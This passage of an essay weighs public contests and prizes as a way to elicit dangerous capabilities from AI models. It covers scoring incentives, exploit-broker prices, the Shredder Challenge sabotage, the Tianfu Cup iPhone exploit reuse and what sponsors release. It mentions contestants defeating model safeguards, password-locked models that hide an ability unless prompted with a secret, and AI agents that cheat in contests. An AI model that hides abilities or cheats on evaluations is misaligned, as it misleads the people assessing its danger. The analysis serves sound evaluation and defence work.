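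That estimate assumes every accepted proof was for a planted flaw, but some were for flaws nobody had planted. Even if ten proofs from every team except last-placed Lacrosse were for unplanted flaws, the expected number of shared misses would be only three or four. The overlap has other explanations besides shared tools. Some flaws were hard for any method, and several systems had stopped working before the later challenges arrived. Whatever the cause, a sponsor who used the simple formula would have been overconfident.

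The teams still complemented one another to some extent. For example, they found 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing could not. A sponsor can encourage this by paying for methods that differ from those already entered, or for solutions to tasks that nobody else has solved. Requiring entrants to use different models would also help if the aim is to learn what teams can build, but not if it is to test a particular model.

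A single team can get some of the same benefit by trying several methods. Palisade chose the puzzles for AI vs. Humans so that its own agent, a version of the one that had done well on InterCode-CTF, would solve about half of them. That agent solved 14 of the 20, while the off-the-shelf tool that Palisade also entered solved 19. Palisade got the higher score by running a second agent, which it could have done without a contest.

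Open entry also lets a sponsor find teams it does not already know about. According to Petrov and Volkov, Palisade invited 14 start-ups, research groups and AI companies, and only two accepted. CAI, the team that finished first among the AI entrants in both contests, had not been invited and contacted the organisers itself. An agency that awarded contracts only to teams it already knew might never have considered CAI.

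### What a contest without a winner rules out

If seven independent teams try and all fail, the sponsor can ask how large *p* could be without making that result surprising. The usual convention is to find the value at which seven failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^7 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35.

After seven failures, the 95% upper limit on the share of teams that could manage the task is about 35%, so the result is still just compatible with one team in three being able to do it. By the same formula, the 15 failures in the 2004 desert race gave a limit of 18%, which applied only to the teams and technology of that time.

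| Independent teams that all fail | 95% upper limit on *p* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the teams share methods, the sponsor should read the limit from a higher row, because seven teams with identical methods provide no more reassurance than one.

Even a low upper limit on a team's chance of success may not be low enough, because attackers may outnumber testers. Suppose each team's true chance is 5%. Seven teams would then all fail about 70% of the time, and officials might conclude that the model was harmless. If 50 equally capable groups later tried to misuse it, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 92%.

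The calculation also assumes that the entrants are typical of potential attackers. If the strongest teams stay away, as the start-ups did from Palisade's contests, *p* applies only to the weaker teams that entered. Serious attackers may also work longer than the contest lasts.

A contest without a winner cannot show that a model is safe, but it lowers a reasonable person's estimate of the danger by more than one team's failure would. The size of the drop depends on what that person believed beforehand. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that each team had a 20% chance of finding a dangerous capability or no chance at all. After seven independent failures, that person should lower the estimated chance of danger from 50% to about 17%. One failure would lower it only to about 44%.

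### Whether more rivals help

The calculations so far assume that each team tries equally hard no matter how many others enter. Economists have long doubted this, because each new rival lowers every other entrant's chance of winning. In some of their models, the ideal contest has only two competitors.

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested this idea using 9,661 contests on 645 problems, held between 2001 and 2007 by TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. TopCoder divided the programmers in each event into groups of up to 20, gave every group the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them, and ranked people within each group. Group sizes varied more or less by accident because some people who signed up didn't appear. The researchers could therefore compare larger and smaller groups on the same problem, after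 allowing for differences in skill.

Each additional competitor lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, against an overall average of 283. The best score in the group fell by only 0.9 points, which could easily have been chance. The researchers' explanation is that people try less hard in a larger group, but the group has more chances to produce an exceptional answer, and these two effects nearly cancel.

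In TopCoder's programming contests, results depended on the kind of problem. TopCoder sorted its problems into 16 fields, such as geometry and sorting. Problems from a single field usually had a standard solution, while problems that combined fields were less predictable. In one single-field problem, competitors had to work out how many playing cards they would need to build a bridge over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 answers were correct. Another problem, about basketball strategy, mixed geometry with other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

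| Change for each additional competitor | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from one field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems that combine fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The rise of 2.2 points is small and, given the uncertainty in the estimates, might be zero. There is stronger evidence that extra rivals made even the best result worse on routine problems but not on unpredictable ones.

Nobody knows in advance which method will elicit a dangerous capability from a new model, so a contest with many entrants seems well suited to the search. But some of the work is routine, such as running a standard harness with a bigger token budget. That takes money and patience, and a sponsor would do better to pay one competent team to do it than to have 50 entrants repeat it.

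Almost all the groups in the study had between 15 and 20 people, so it doesn't compare one team with many and can't show how large an AI contest should be. Its competitors spent 75 minutes, whereas someone building an AI agent may spend weeks and will think harder about the odds of winning. Prize money doesn't seem to be what discouraged people, because the average score fell just as much in contests without it. The researchers found that reputation mattered a great deal to the competitors, and a public ranking of AI agents would probably create similar pressures.

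### What outsiders usually lack

An outside team may have better ideas than the in-house team and still get a lower score because it has worse access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. The researchers propose three levels:

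- **Level 1.** Evaluators can send the model inputs and read its outputs ("black-box" access), and they get minimal information about it.
- **Level 2.** They get partial access to the model's workings ("grey-box") and substantial information.
- **Level 3.** They get full access to the model's workings ("white-box") and comprehensive information.

Contestants usually have the first level of access or less, and some public contests hide even the model's name. Contestants also tend to get the model after its release, when a warning is less useful. Coefficient Giving expects access to become harder for all outside evaluators to get as developers tighten security.

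Safeguards can keep even a large group of contestants from finding a capability, as SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest. Contestants also can't train the model to stop refusing or to get better at the task unless they have its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or the developer sells training as a service.

Computing costs discourage outsiders too. Each of the AI Security Institute's long hacking runs cost about $10. At that price, ten attempts at each of the 62 puzzles in Cyber Apocalypse would cost about $6,200, while the best AI team in Palisade's other contest won $750. A sponsor can solve this problem by supplying credits, as DARPA did.

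The slowness of contests is harder to fix. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings in four days, while DARPA's AI contest took two years. An agency could shorten the delay by keeping a list of approved entrants and a contest platform ready for each new model, but the result would be closer to a panel of contractors than an open contest.

When a model's weights are published, contestants have nearly the same access as an in-house team. They can remove the safeguards, train the model further and do anything else an in-house team can, if they can afford the computing. Open models trail closed ones at hacking, so a contest on an open model cannot give officials a warning before the leading closed model comes out. It can still show what people will be able to do with a model that nobody can withdraw.

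### A fair comparison

No published study appears to have compared a crowd with a single team using the same model, tasks and budget. Palisade's contests come closest, but the entrants chose their own models and spent very different amounts of time. Zhang and colleagues recommend including baseline systems in future contests, which would help but would not replace a comparison with a skilled team trying its best.

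An agency could run the missing experiment with three groups:

| Group | Who takes part | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| One team | Professional testers | Together, for the whole period |
| Several teams | Equally skilled professionals | Separately, without sharing results |
| Open contest | Anyone who qualifies | Separately, for prizes |

A contest divides the work among separate teams and also brings in new people. The middle group, several professional teams working separately, helps distinguish the effects of these two changes. If those teams beat the single team and the open contest does no better than they do, the benefit comes from working separately, and an agency could get it without offering prizes or recruiting new people.

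Every group would receive the same version of one model with its safeguards removed, or an open model if the developer won't allow that. The groups would develop their harnesses on practice tasks. The organisers would then run each harness on new, unpublished tasks, with a fixed token budget and no human help, so that contestants couldn't solve the tasks themselves or tune a harness to them. The tasks should range from easy to very hard.

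Equal budgets are harder to define because the agency pays the professionals for every hour, while most contestants work unpaid. The organisers would need to record both the agency's spending and the hours everyone worked, since a contest might cost the government little and still use far more labour. Coefficient Giving lists how to measure human effort in such tests as an open research question.

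Each group would also need the same total number of scored attempts, because a crowd has more chances to be lucky. Suppose 20 contestants enter equally good harnesses, each with an even chance of solving each of 40 tasks. On average they would solve half, but the best of the 20 would typically score about 65%. An equally good team with one scored run would typically look 15 points worse through luck alone. The organisers could check for this by rerunning the winning harness on new tasks.

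Scores alone would show which group got more out of the model, but not how much ability every group had missed. To measure that, the organisers could add a model with a known hidden ability. Researchers have made "password-locked" models, which perform poorly on a task unless the prompt contains a secret password. The organisers could measure the model's full score with the password, then see how much of that score each group recovered without the password. A deliberately locked ability may be easier or harder to bring out than one that nobody has noticed, so this test should supplement the tests on ordinary models.

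Chance could decide a single experiment comparing a crowd of contestants with one professional team. If the two were equally good, the crowd would win on five models in a row only about 3% of the time, so five models is a reasonable minimum. The organisers should also record each group's best score every day, because a crowd that overtakes the team after six weeks is of little help to an official who has to decide in two.

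## How prizes and rankings distort what is measured

A fair comparison between a crowd and an in-house team also depends on what the contestants are trying to achieve. They respond to the prize as well as the task, which can make their scores a less accurate measure of the ability the sponsor is interested in.

### Playing for points

In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA gave three times as many points for a patch as for a proof of vulnerability, and it reduced the scores of systems that were often wrong. The teams had to decide whether to submit patches for flaws they suspected but could not prove.

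The scoring formula barely penalized the first few wrong guesses. For example, a system might earn 12 points for proving, patching and bundling one flaw, then submit some incorrect patches.

| Wrong patches | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2.4 |

A correct guess could earn nearly 6 points, so the first guess was worth making even with a 1% chance of being right.

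Theori gambled on submitting patches it had not confirmed with a proof. Based on interviews the teams gave before the results, Trail of Bits expected Theori's system to submit up to two of these speculative patches for each confirmed one. Team Atlanta's system could also patch without proofs, but the team "deliberately chose not to" use that ability.

The accuracy penalty dropped Theori from second place to third, behind Trail of Bits, but submitting patches without proofs may not have been the cause. Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches that had no proofs, worth between 9 and 18 points before penalties, which is roughly what the penalty took away. Zhang and colleagues found that only 31.7% of Theori's patches were accurate, but the wrong ones came in bursts on one or two challenges, and the researchers suspect that the system failed to remove duplicates. A penalty 40% as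 large would have left Theori in second place, so the order of the two teams depended on how heavily DARPA penalized errors.

The cautious teams are a bigger problem for a sponsor looking for dangerous capabilities. The final did not measure how well the winning system could patch suspected flaws it had not proved, because its designers had switched that ability off. An attacker can often fail many times with little harm. A contest meant to measure attacking skill should therefore penalise failures only where they would alert the target, and it could require each system to log the answers it decided not to submit.

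The rules also rewarded speed but not low spending. Theori (2025) explains that its system set three language models to work on the same suspected flaw at once, which cost more but produced a proof sooner. The spending figures from the final may therefore overstate what a patient user would need to spend.

### What the prize pays for

CAI, the leading AI entrant in AI vs. Humans, won $750 with a harness that took about 500 hours to build. The prize came to about $1.50 per hour of work, and the developers could not have counted on winning it.

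The harness's developers had reasons besides prize money to do the work. *CAI* presents the harness as a free alternative to commercial services that pay outsiders to find software flaws, and its developers also used it to look for such flaws. Placing high against human teams was good publicity for the project. Most of what the contest measured came from earlier investment and the developers' interest in their reputation.

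Petrov and Volkov stress that AI teams solved nearly every puzzle for a prize pool of only $7,500. The performance cost far more than that to produce. CAI's 500 hours alone would have come to $25,000 at $50 an hour. An agency planning another contest could not assume that a team with a finished harness would enter again, or that doubling the prize would buy twice the work. Petrov and Volkov suggest that the start-ups that declined already had customers or could prove themselves through rankings on bug-bounty sites. If so, a slightly larger prize would not have changed their minds.

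A sponsor could ask entrants how many hours they worked before and after it announced the prize, and could vary the prize across similar contests to see whether entrants work more when the prize is larger. If the sponsor needs new work from a particular team, paying for development directly is more dependable than offering a prize. DARPA paid the AI Cyber Challenge finalists this way.

### Methods worth more in secret

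Some people can earn more by keeping a method secret than by entering it in a contest. The best price comparison involves Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers who break into fully updated phones, browsers and other products. *Edge Under Siege*, published by TrendAI, which runs Pwn2Own, lists the contest's 2023 and 2024 prizes alongside Crowdfense's prices. Crowdfense is a broker in the United Arab Emirates that buys secret attacks and sells them to institutional clients.

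| What the attack does | Pwn2Own prize | Crowdfense price |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over a phone | $150,000–$250,000 | $5–7 million |
| Takes over a desktop browser | $85,000–$200,000 | $300,000 (Firefox) to $1.5 million (Chrome) |
| Escapes from a virtual machine | $150,000–$250,000 | $500,000 |
| Takes over a home router | $3,000–$25,000 | $50,000 |
| Turns limited access to Windows into full control | $30,000–$90,000 | $100,000 |

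TrendAI estimates that brokers pay 20 to 40 times the Pwn2Own prize for phone attacks. They pay more because their clients can use an attack for as long as it stays secret, whereas Pwn2Own's organisers report the flaws to the manufacturer. The premium for the Windows attack is much smaller, so the temptation to skip the contest depends heavily on the target.

These are advertised prices, not records of sales. SecurityWeek reported that the Russian broker Operation Zero offered even more, up to $20 million for phone attacks, but 9to5Mac cautions that war and sanctions may have inflated Russian prices. Researchers who want a flaw fixed also have better-paid options than a contest. Apple has doubled its top reward to $2 million, for an attack that needs no action by the phone's owner.

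In 2012, the French security company Vupen broke into Google's Chrome browser at the Pwn2Own contest but refused to share its full method with Google. Google had withdrawn its sponsorship of the contest because contestants could keep secret how they escaped the sandbox that isolates a browser from the rest of the computer. TechCentral.ie's *Chrome succumbs to Pwn2Own contest hack* reports that Google then set up its own event, Pwnium, with awards of up to $60,000 each. Vupen skipped it. Its chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, said, "We wouldn't share this with Google for even $1 million," according to HITB, a security news site. Softpedia's *Government agencies that want to snoop around pay 5 times Google's bounty* (2012) attributes the refusal to what Vupen could earn from government agencies.

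A contestant can also enter a competition and still withhold valuable findings. Scary Beast Security's *$60k is more than enough to encourage disclosure of full exploits* (2012) complains that Vupen won its Pwn2Own prize with "a doomed asset", a flaw whose fix was already on its way to users. Two other contestants entered a Firefox attack at the last minute and won a $30,000 second prize. According to the post, they may have waited to see whether a prize was still available, and might have kept the flaw to themselves if it wasn't.

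But many people accept the lower price. For example, two hackers gave Google every detail of their attacks for $60,000 each. A missing entry also doesn't always mean that someone is keeping a working method secret. In October 2025 a contestant withdrew a WhatsApp attack that could have won $1 million at Pwn2Own, and SecurityWeek (2025) reported that doubts about its technical viability appeared to be correct.

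Brokers' lists price individual flaws, not harnesses, but the same reasoning applies to a harness that can find such flaws. Its owner gains from entering a contest if

chance of winning × prize + value of publicity > value lost by revealing the method.

An entrant who has an even chance of winning $50,000, but would lose $100,000 by revealing the method, comes out ahead only if the publicity is worth more than $75,000. Students and academics may well gain that much over a career. A company can too, if it sells something that stays valuable after a public demonstration, as the maker of Mayhem did when it won military contracts. People who sell attacks to intelligence agencies usually can't gain that much from publicity, and criminals have further reasons to avoid a government contest. The entrants are therefore likely to under-represent the groups a sponsor most wants to learn about.

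The sponsor can reduce what entrants lose by taking part, rather than raise the prize. Entrants could run a sealed harness on the sponsor's computers, and the sponsor would inspect only the results. Google objected to partial secrecy because it needed the details to fix its browser, but an agency that wants to know whether an attack is possible needs fewer details, though it would still need enough access to rule out cheating. Paying everyone who reaches the goal, not only the first, would also remove the reason to wait and see whether a prize is left.

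### Companies with a stake in the score

AI companies can have conflicting interests in how these contests turn out. A company that wants to release a model without restrictions benefits from a low danger score, but a high score for hacking skill helps it sell the same model to security teams.

*CAI* accuses the major AI companies of playing down what their models can do. Its developers got more out of the models than the companies' statements led them to expect, but weak in-house elicitation would produce the same gap without any intent to mislead. The developers also have their own hacking tool to promote.

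Companies can influence what a contest measures by giving teams credits for commercial models. The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge had such credits, and only one used an open model that it had trained further. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the cost and uncertainty of training, but the credits probably also encouraged teams to choose commercial models. As a result, the contest revealed little about open models. The researchers recommend a separate track for open models, which would help.

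Financial ties can also continue after a contest. Team Atlanta gave $2 million, half its prize, to a Georgia Tech laboratory to continue the work, and OpenAI added a donation and more credits. These donations came after the final and are not evidence that the result was biased, but a team that hopes for such support has a reason not to embarrass a possible donor.

Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest. Kahn reports that it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped fund its $300,000 public contest. There is no sign that it has softened a result, but a government relying on such a contest should have someone independent choose the tasks and check the judging. The British institute did some of this in 2025 by deciding appeals.

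A company can improve its score by training a model on tasks like those in a recurring contest. DARPA made this harder by having people write most of the software flaws in its contest by hand, so that models could not have seen them in training. A sponsor can also choose which version of each model to test before it finishes writing the tasks, and run the tests from accounts that the developer cannot recognise.

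Contestants can also tune a system to a contest by accident. Team Atlanta's system was meant to leave the organisers' test programs alone, and it recognised them by the word "fuzz" in the file path, which had worked in every earlier round. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of whole projects, so the system might not have patched anything in them. The team fixed the rule in time, and none of the projects in the final had such a name, but a rule like that could easily fail on software outside the contest.

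### Sabotage in the Shredder Challenge

In October 2011 DARPA posted images of five handwritten documents that it had shredded into more than 10,000 pieces. It offered $50,000 to the first team to reconstruct them and solve the puzzles they contained. *Shredder Challenge solved* (2011) reports that almost 9,000 teams registered.

A team at the University of California, San Diego, entered two weeks late and invited anyone on the internet to help move the pieces around a shared virtual board. If the team won, it promised to pay helpers $1 for each correct match and smaller amounts to the people who had recruited them. More than 3,600 people joined, and within days the team was near the top of the rankings.

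On 20 November DARPA updated its public leaderboard to show this progress. That night somebody began scattering pieces the crowd had already matched. Over the next two nights the attacker also stacked pieces in piles and pushed others off the board. UC San Diego had recorded every move and could restore the puzzle, but its volunteers' confidence did not recover. The team's defences also hindered honest helpers, and for the last puzzle it restricted work to a group drawn from its 20 best performers. The team finished sixth.

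An anonymous emailer claimed that a horde of hackers had taken part in the attack. A data scientist later found that two people had done almost all the damage, using about 1% of the moves and 2% of the time that the crowd had needed to assemble the pieces. Harris interviewed the main attacker, a software engineer he calls Adam, for *How A Lone Hacker Shredded the Myth of Crowdsourcing*. Adam was a minor contestant who had entered with one friend, did not expect to win, and had help from another friend with the sabotage. He considered crowdsourcing a form of cheating and could find no rule against interfering with it.

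The team's leader, Manuel Cebrian, was sure the team would have solved the challenge within a week if nobody had attacked it. Nobody can check this, and one reason for doubt is that the last puzzle was by far the largest. But the crowd worked only two-thirds as efficiently after the attacks, so its sixth-place finish is a poor measure of what it could have done. A sponsor who looked only at the final ranking might have concluded that crowds are bad at this kind of problem.

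Cebrian and a colleague later used game theory to argue that everyone in a contest like this should be expected to attack, however difficult that is. That prediction seems too strong. Adam attacked for fun, but Otavio Good, who led the winning team, said its members had discussed sabotaging the San Diego team and agreed not to, even though they had $50,000 to gain.

A larger prize still makes sabotage more profitable and can attract better saboteurs than Adam. DARPA offered far more money in 2016, but it guarded that contest closely, and its monitors found no attempt to subvert it. In a contest for AI agents, the models themselves also sometimes cheat. Sponsors can run each entry on separate computers, explicitly forbid interference, and keep the rankings private until the end so that nobody knows whom to attack.

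Some interference is useful, however. Trail of Bits built a system to pick out proofs that might defeat its rivals' patches. Such a system could expose weak patches without preventing any team from working.

### Paying people to create danger

A contest that rewards people for showing that a model is dangerous also gives them a reason to make it more dangerous. Perhaps nobody has a harness that can break into a certain kind of network before the contest, but afterwards the winner has one, the losers have partial versions, and everyone who follows the contest knows that it can be done. CAI's developers published their harness so that advanced hacking tools wouldn't be limited to rich companies and governments. They also report that it helped people without security training find significant flaws, and attackers can get the same help.

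The usual reply is that attackers would find the method anyway, so defenders should find it first. Pwn2Own offers some support for this. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (2025) records several "collisions", in which a contestant used a flaw that had already appeared in the contest. One team needed three flaws to break into a household lighting controller, and rivals had already used two of them. If separate researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers probably can as well.

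The third flaw was new, though, and the organisers had told everyone which products to attack. Without the contest, far fewer people might have examined a light controller. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in late 2026 that attackers can also be slow to adopt the best available methods.

The reply that people would look for dangerous methods even without a prize is most convincing where a market for secret methods already exists. Brokers were offering millions of dollars for phone attacks, so a contest prize of $250,000 can hardly have created the incentive to look for them. The reply is much weaker for methods of getting biological weapons advice from a model, because few people have a lawful reason to develop one and a prize could be the main reason skilled people try. Zhang and colleagues defend publishing work on automated hacking partly because the same systems also repair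 flaws, which a method of getting biological weapons advice does not do.

Measuring how often separate teams find the same methods would help to settle the matter. If one team finds *m* methods, another finds *n*, and *k* are common to both, a standard estimate of the number available to find is

*m* × *n* / *k*.

If two teams each find ten methods and five are the same, the estimated total is 20, and another team of equal skill would have about an even chance of finding any particular one. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100 and the chance is one in ten. Teams that share tools will find more of the same methods than unconnected teams would, so a sponsor should compare teams with different backgrounds.

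A contest can also do harm by bringing a discovery forward, even if somebody would eventually have made it. A sponsor could keep the winning methods secret for a year or two and watch for them in real attacks and published tools. If most appeared within a few months, the prize probably made little difference to when attackers got them. If none appeared, the contest more likely produced something new, although the most careful attackers might have been using the same methods undetected.

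## Keeping dangerous results from doing harm

The best-documented case of a prize-winning attack being used outside the contest comes from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking competition. Chinese researchers had earlier competed abroad at Pwn2Own, and Lawfare reports that their share of the prize money there rose from 13% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2017. According to Threatpost, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, complained that flaws could "no longer be used" once contestants had made them public, and said that researchers and their know-how should "stay in China".

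The Chinese government soon barred its citizens from hacking contests abroad. According to MERICS's *Chinese hackers are expected to put their country first*, this also deprived them of a chance to impress international employers. The first Tianfu Cup took place in Chengdu in November 2018, with more than $1 million in prizes.

Qixun Zhao, a researcher at Qihoo 360, won the top prize of $200,000 by taking control of an up-to-date iPhone. The phone's user only had to visit a web page. *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 5* (Beer, 2019), Google's analysis of the flaw, dates the win to 17 November 2018 and Apple's repair to 22 January 2019. Before the repair, attackers used the same flaw against visitors to real websites. Apple's *A message about iOS security* (2019) reported that the attacks lasted roughly two months and involved fewer than a dozen sites, all with content about the Uyghurs, a mostly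 Muslim people in western China.

### How the attackers may have got the flaw

Neither Google nor Apple said that the attackers got the flaw from the contest. Beer called it a "three way collision" between the attackers, Zhao and Brandon Azad. Azad, a Google researcher, found the flaw independently and reported it to Apple on 6 December.

In May 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that American surveillance had captured the full details of the attack on the Uyghurs, and that they matched Zhao's winning attack. Slashdot's *How China Turned a Prize-Winning iPhone Hack Against the Uyghurs* excerpts the article. US officials concluded that Zhao's attack had quickly reached Chinese intelligence. The magazine reported that Apple had also found the two attacks to be the same, though Apple and Google declined to comment.

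Zhao strongly denied involvement. Techdirt's *Chinese Government's Hacker Competition Is Being Used To Find Exploits* (2021) quotes the magazine's account, in which he said he could not remember who had received his code and suggested that attackers had probably used it "after the patch release". Google's and Apple's findings contradict his timing, but they are not evidence that he took part. Threatpost notes that Chinese law requires people and organisations to help intelligence agencies on request, so someone else could have passed the code on.

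The American account relies on unnamed officials and unpublished evidence. Two groups could also have found the flaw independently. It lay in an unfinished feature that, by Beer's account, would have crashed the phone of any Apple developer who tried to use it, and Azad reported it within three weeks of the contest. But groups that find the same flaw independently usually write different attacks, so if the officials are right that the code itself matched, a handover is more likely.

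The public would have learned about as much from a win at Pwn2Own as it did from Zhao's win, but the details would have gone to different people. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Pwn2Own passes flaws to the makers of the products, whereas a 2018 regulation required Chinese contestants to report them to their government first. Apple released its repair 47 days after Azad's report. If it had received Zhao's flaw on the day he won and worked at the same speed, the repair would have come out on 3 January, 19 days earlier than it did. And if the American account is correct, the attackers would probably not have had the contest's code.

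The Conversation's *A Chinese hacking competition may have given Beijing new ways to spy* blames contests that admit only one country's hackers. Who can enter seems to matter less than who receives the flaws afterwards. American law also bars most foreigners from winning cash prizes, but DARPA sent the real flaws found in its AI contest to the people who could fix them.

### China's reporting rules and the later cups

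China tightened its rules on software flaws in September 2021. Companies that make network products must now report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it, usually long before they have a fix. Independent researchers may still report an unpublished flaw to a foreign product's maker, but not to any other foreign organisation, which would rule out the organisers of Pwn2Own. VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* notes that Microsoft has linked the reporting requirement to the state's stockpiling of flaws.

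Leaked files attributed to i-Soon, a Chinese security company, suggest a similar use of the cup. Insurance Journal describes a chat in which employees discussed a request to the Ministry of Public Security, China's main police agency, for zero-days found at the cup.

The Tianfu Cup did not take place in 2024 or 2025. It returned on 29 and 30 January 2026. Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy* cites a finding by the research firm Natto Thoughts that the same ministry was organising it. VPNCentral puts the prize money at about $140,000, down from $1.9 million in 2021. The targets included the iPhone 17 and Windows 11, and a new track tested AI agents that hunt for flaws. The organisers published no results, so foreign companies do not know whether or how anyone broke into their products.

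### Five things a contest can release

In 2018 the Tianfu Cup's organisers announced that someone could take over an iPhone, and the working attack was apparently passed on separately. A sponsor can make separate decisions about releasing a finding, the method behind it, the scores, the tasks and the harness.

| What the sponsor releases | Who gains | How quickly defenders can respond |
|---|---|---|
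| That a capability exists | Defenders and officials who had doubted it, and rivals who now know the goal is within reach | They can start preparing at once, but have nothing specific to fix |
| Scores | Officials and customers comparing models, and attackers choosing one | A developer can restrict access to a closed model within days |
| Tasks | Researchers checking the result, and developers who want to train on the tasks | The sponsor needs new tasks, which can take months to build |
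| Harness | Anyone without the skill to build one, including defenders | They need weeks or months to run it on their own software and repair what it finds |
| Working attack | Attackers, immediately | A software repair takes days to weeks, plus the time users take to install it |

The last row applies only to software. A phone's maker can fix a flaw and send the fix to every customer. Google waited about seven months after Apple's fix to publish Beer's line-by-line account of the iPhone attack, and by then anyone who had updated their phone was safe from it.

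If a closed model can help someone make a weapon, its developer can add a filter or withdraw the model, perhaps within hours. But the model still has the ability, and contestants have eventually got past the safeguards of every model in the large public contests. If the model's weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies. Once someone has written down instructions that work, changing the model no longer helps. The remaining defences are physical, such as checks on who buys DNA, better detection of outbreaks, and vaccines, and some take years.

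Hacking skill falls somewhere between the two. Defenders can repair each flaw that a harness finds, but the harness will go on finding others.

### What happened to the AI Cyber Challenge systems

DARPA released the results of its AI contest in stages. In August 2025 it announced how many real flaws the finalists had found, while the details were still going privately to the software's maintainers. It also required all seven finalists to publish their systems. Four were available on the day DARPA named the winners, and Trail of Bits offered a version of its system that runs on an ordinary laptop.

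The 2025 systems worked on software that people use, so releasing them was riskier than publishing the attacks would have been in 2016, when the targets ran only on DECREE, an operating system invented for the contest. DARPA accepted the risk because it wanted to equip volunteers who maintain open-source projects and could not afford such a tool.

The recorded uses since then are defensive. For example, two of the finalist teams have continued to find flaws in Linux and other software. These reports are encouraging, but they come from the teams that built the systems, so they do not show how many maintainers have adopted the tools. An attacker who used one would also have no reason to report it.

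A harness can also become more dangerous after its release. The finalists' systems got much of their skill from commercial language models, and users can replace a 2025 model with a newer one. A sponsor that decides to publish based on scores from the final therefore hasn't measured what the harness could do with later models. But newer models also need less help from a harness. By 2026 general programming tools could do much of what the specialised systems did, so withholding those systems would have denied attackers less each month.

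There is one small piece of evidence about what a rival gains from published code. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) reports, from a single source familiar with the event, that a team at a Chinese contest in 2017 copied a system published by an entrant in DARPA's 2016 contest and "hoped for the best", but did not win.

Other sponsors have withheld far more than DARPA. Irregular announced GPT-6 Astra's zero-days but not their details, and in OpenAI's biological bounties even the outcome can stay secret. Secrecy makes sense for the prompts and the model's answers, but it is harder to justify for the outcome. Once OpenAI had fixed the weakness, announcing that somebody had defeated the safeguards would give an attacker almost no help.

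### Announcements as signals to rivals

The 2017 contest that attracted the copied system was itself a copy of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. Cary, then an analyst at CSET, reports that Chinese policymakers followed the American contest from its early stages. Its winning machine briefly led some human teams at DEF CON. Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a think tank under China's industry ministry, called this the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity", after the program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go earlier that year. In 2017 he urged China to speed up work on offensive and defensive "robots" of the same kind.

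The first Robot Hacking Game took place in Wuhan late that year. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, supervised it with the internet regulator and the education ministry. Teams decorated their server racks with coloured lights and logos, as DARPA's finalists had. Three of the twenty-two teams came from abroad, one each from the United States, Russia and Ukraine, according to Schneier's *AIs as Computer Hackers*. The National University of Defense Technology, a military academy, won. Later contests were for Chinese teams only.

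China held at least seven such contests by 2021, while DARPA held none in the same period. The armed forces gradually took over the contests. A military university helped supervise one of the later ones, and a laboratory under the department that oversees weapons development ran another in 2021. In that contest, an automated system supported each pair of human hackers. Prizes were about $50,000, which Cary thinks would not have covered the cost of one researcher in the United States. Chinese universities and companies entered anyway because the Communist Party had made the technology a national goal.

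DARPA's contest was one of several causes. Xi Jinping had announced the aim of making China a "cyber powerhouse" in 2014, two years before the final. Xu was also impressed by AlphaGo and by WannaCry, malicious software that spread through computers around the world in 2017. The broader growth of Chinese hacking contests also has other causes. The Atlantic Council counted 129 competitions since 2004, with 45 to 56 held in each of the latest three years, and most of these are ordinary contests for people. But the Wuhan event imitated DARPA's so closely that the American contest must have supplied at least the format, and probably some of the urgency.

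The pattern may be continuing. In August 2026 Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies helped run an "AI x Cybersecurity Challenge", which drew 290 teams, according to Guangzhou Daily's *Final round of inaugural "AI x Cybersecurity Challenge" held* (2026). Qianlong's *首届“人工智能网络安全挑战赛”决赛在中国香港举行* (2026) reports that the 40 finalists deployed their own AI agents in a simulated attack-and-defence environment. The organisers present it as a contest about defence. Contests for AI agents were common by then, so its resemblance to DARPA's in name and design proves little.

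After 2016, rivals across the Pacific mostly learned that the goal was reachable and how to pursue it. DARPA could not have kept either secret, because it had held the final in public and wanted companies to invest. A sponsor therefore has to weigh the risk of alerting rivals when it decides whether to hold a public contest. Careful editing of the results can protect the methods, but by then rivals have known for months what the sponsor considers possible and worth paying for.

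### The case for publicity

Contest results are useful to defenders as well as to rivals and criminals. If a contest uses a model that is already on sale, anyone with an account can try the same tasks. Skilled attackers may learn what the model can do before the sponsor does, and secrecy then mainly keeps their potential victims from finding out. Early warning matters most to a hospital or water company that needs two years to replace its old computers, and such organizations are also the least able to run their own tests.

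The National Cyber Security Centre forecasts that British companies have perhaps a year before open models match the Astra models at hacking. Companies know this because the AI Security Institute published its results on Zero Energy within weeks of the newest model's release. If the institute had kept the results secret to avoid encouraging attackers, companies would have lost much of that year to prepare, and the open models would still have become available on the same schedule.

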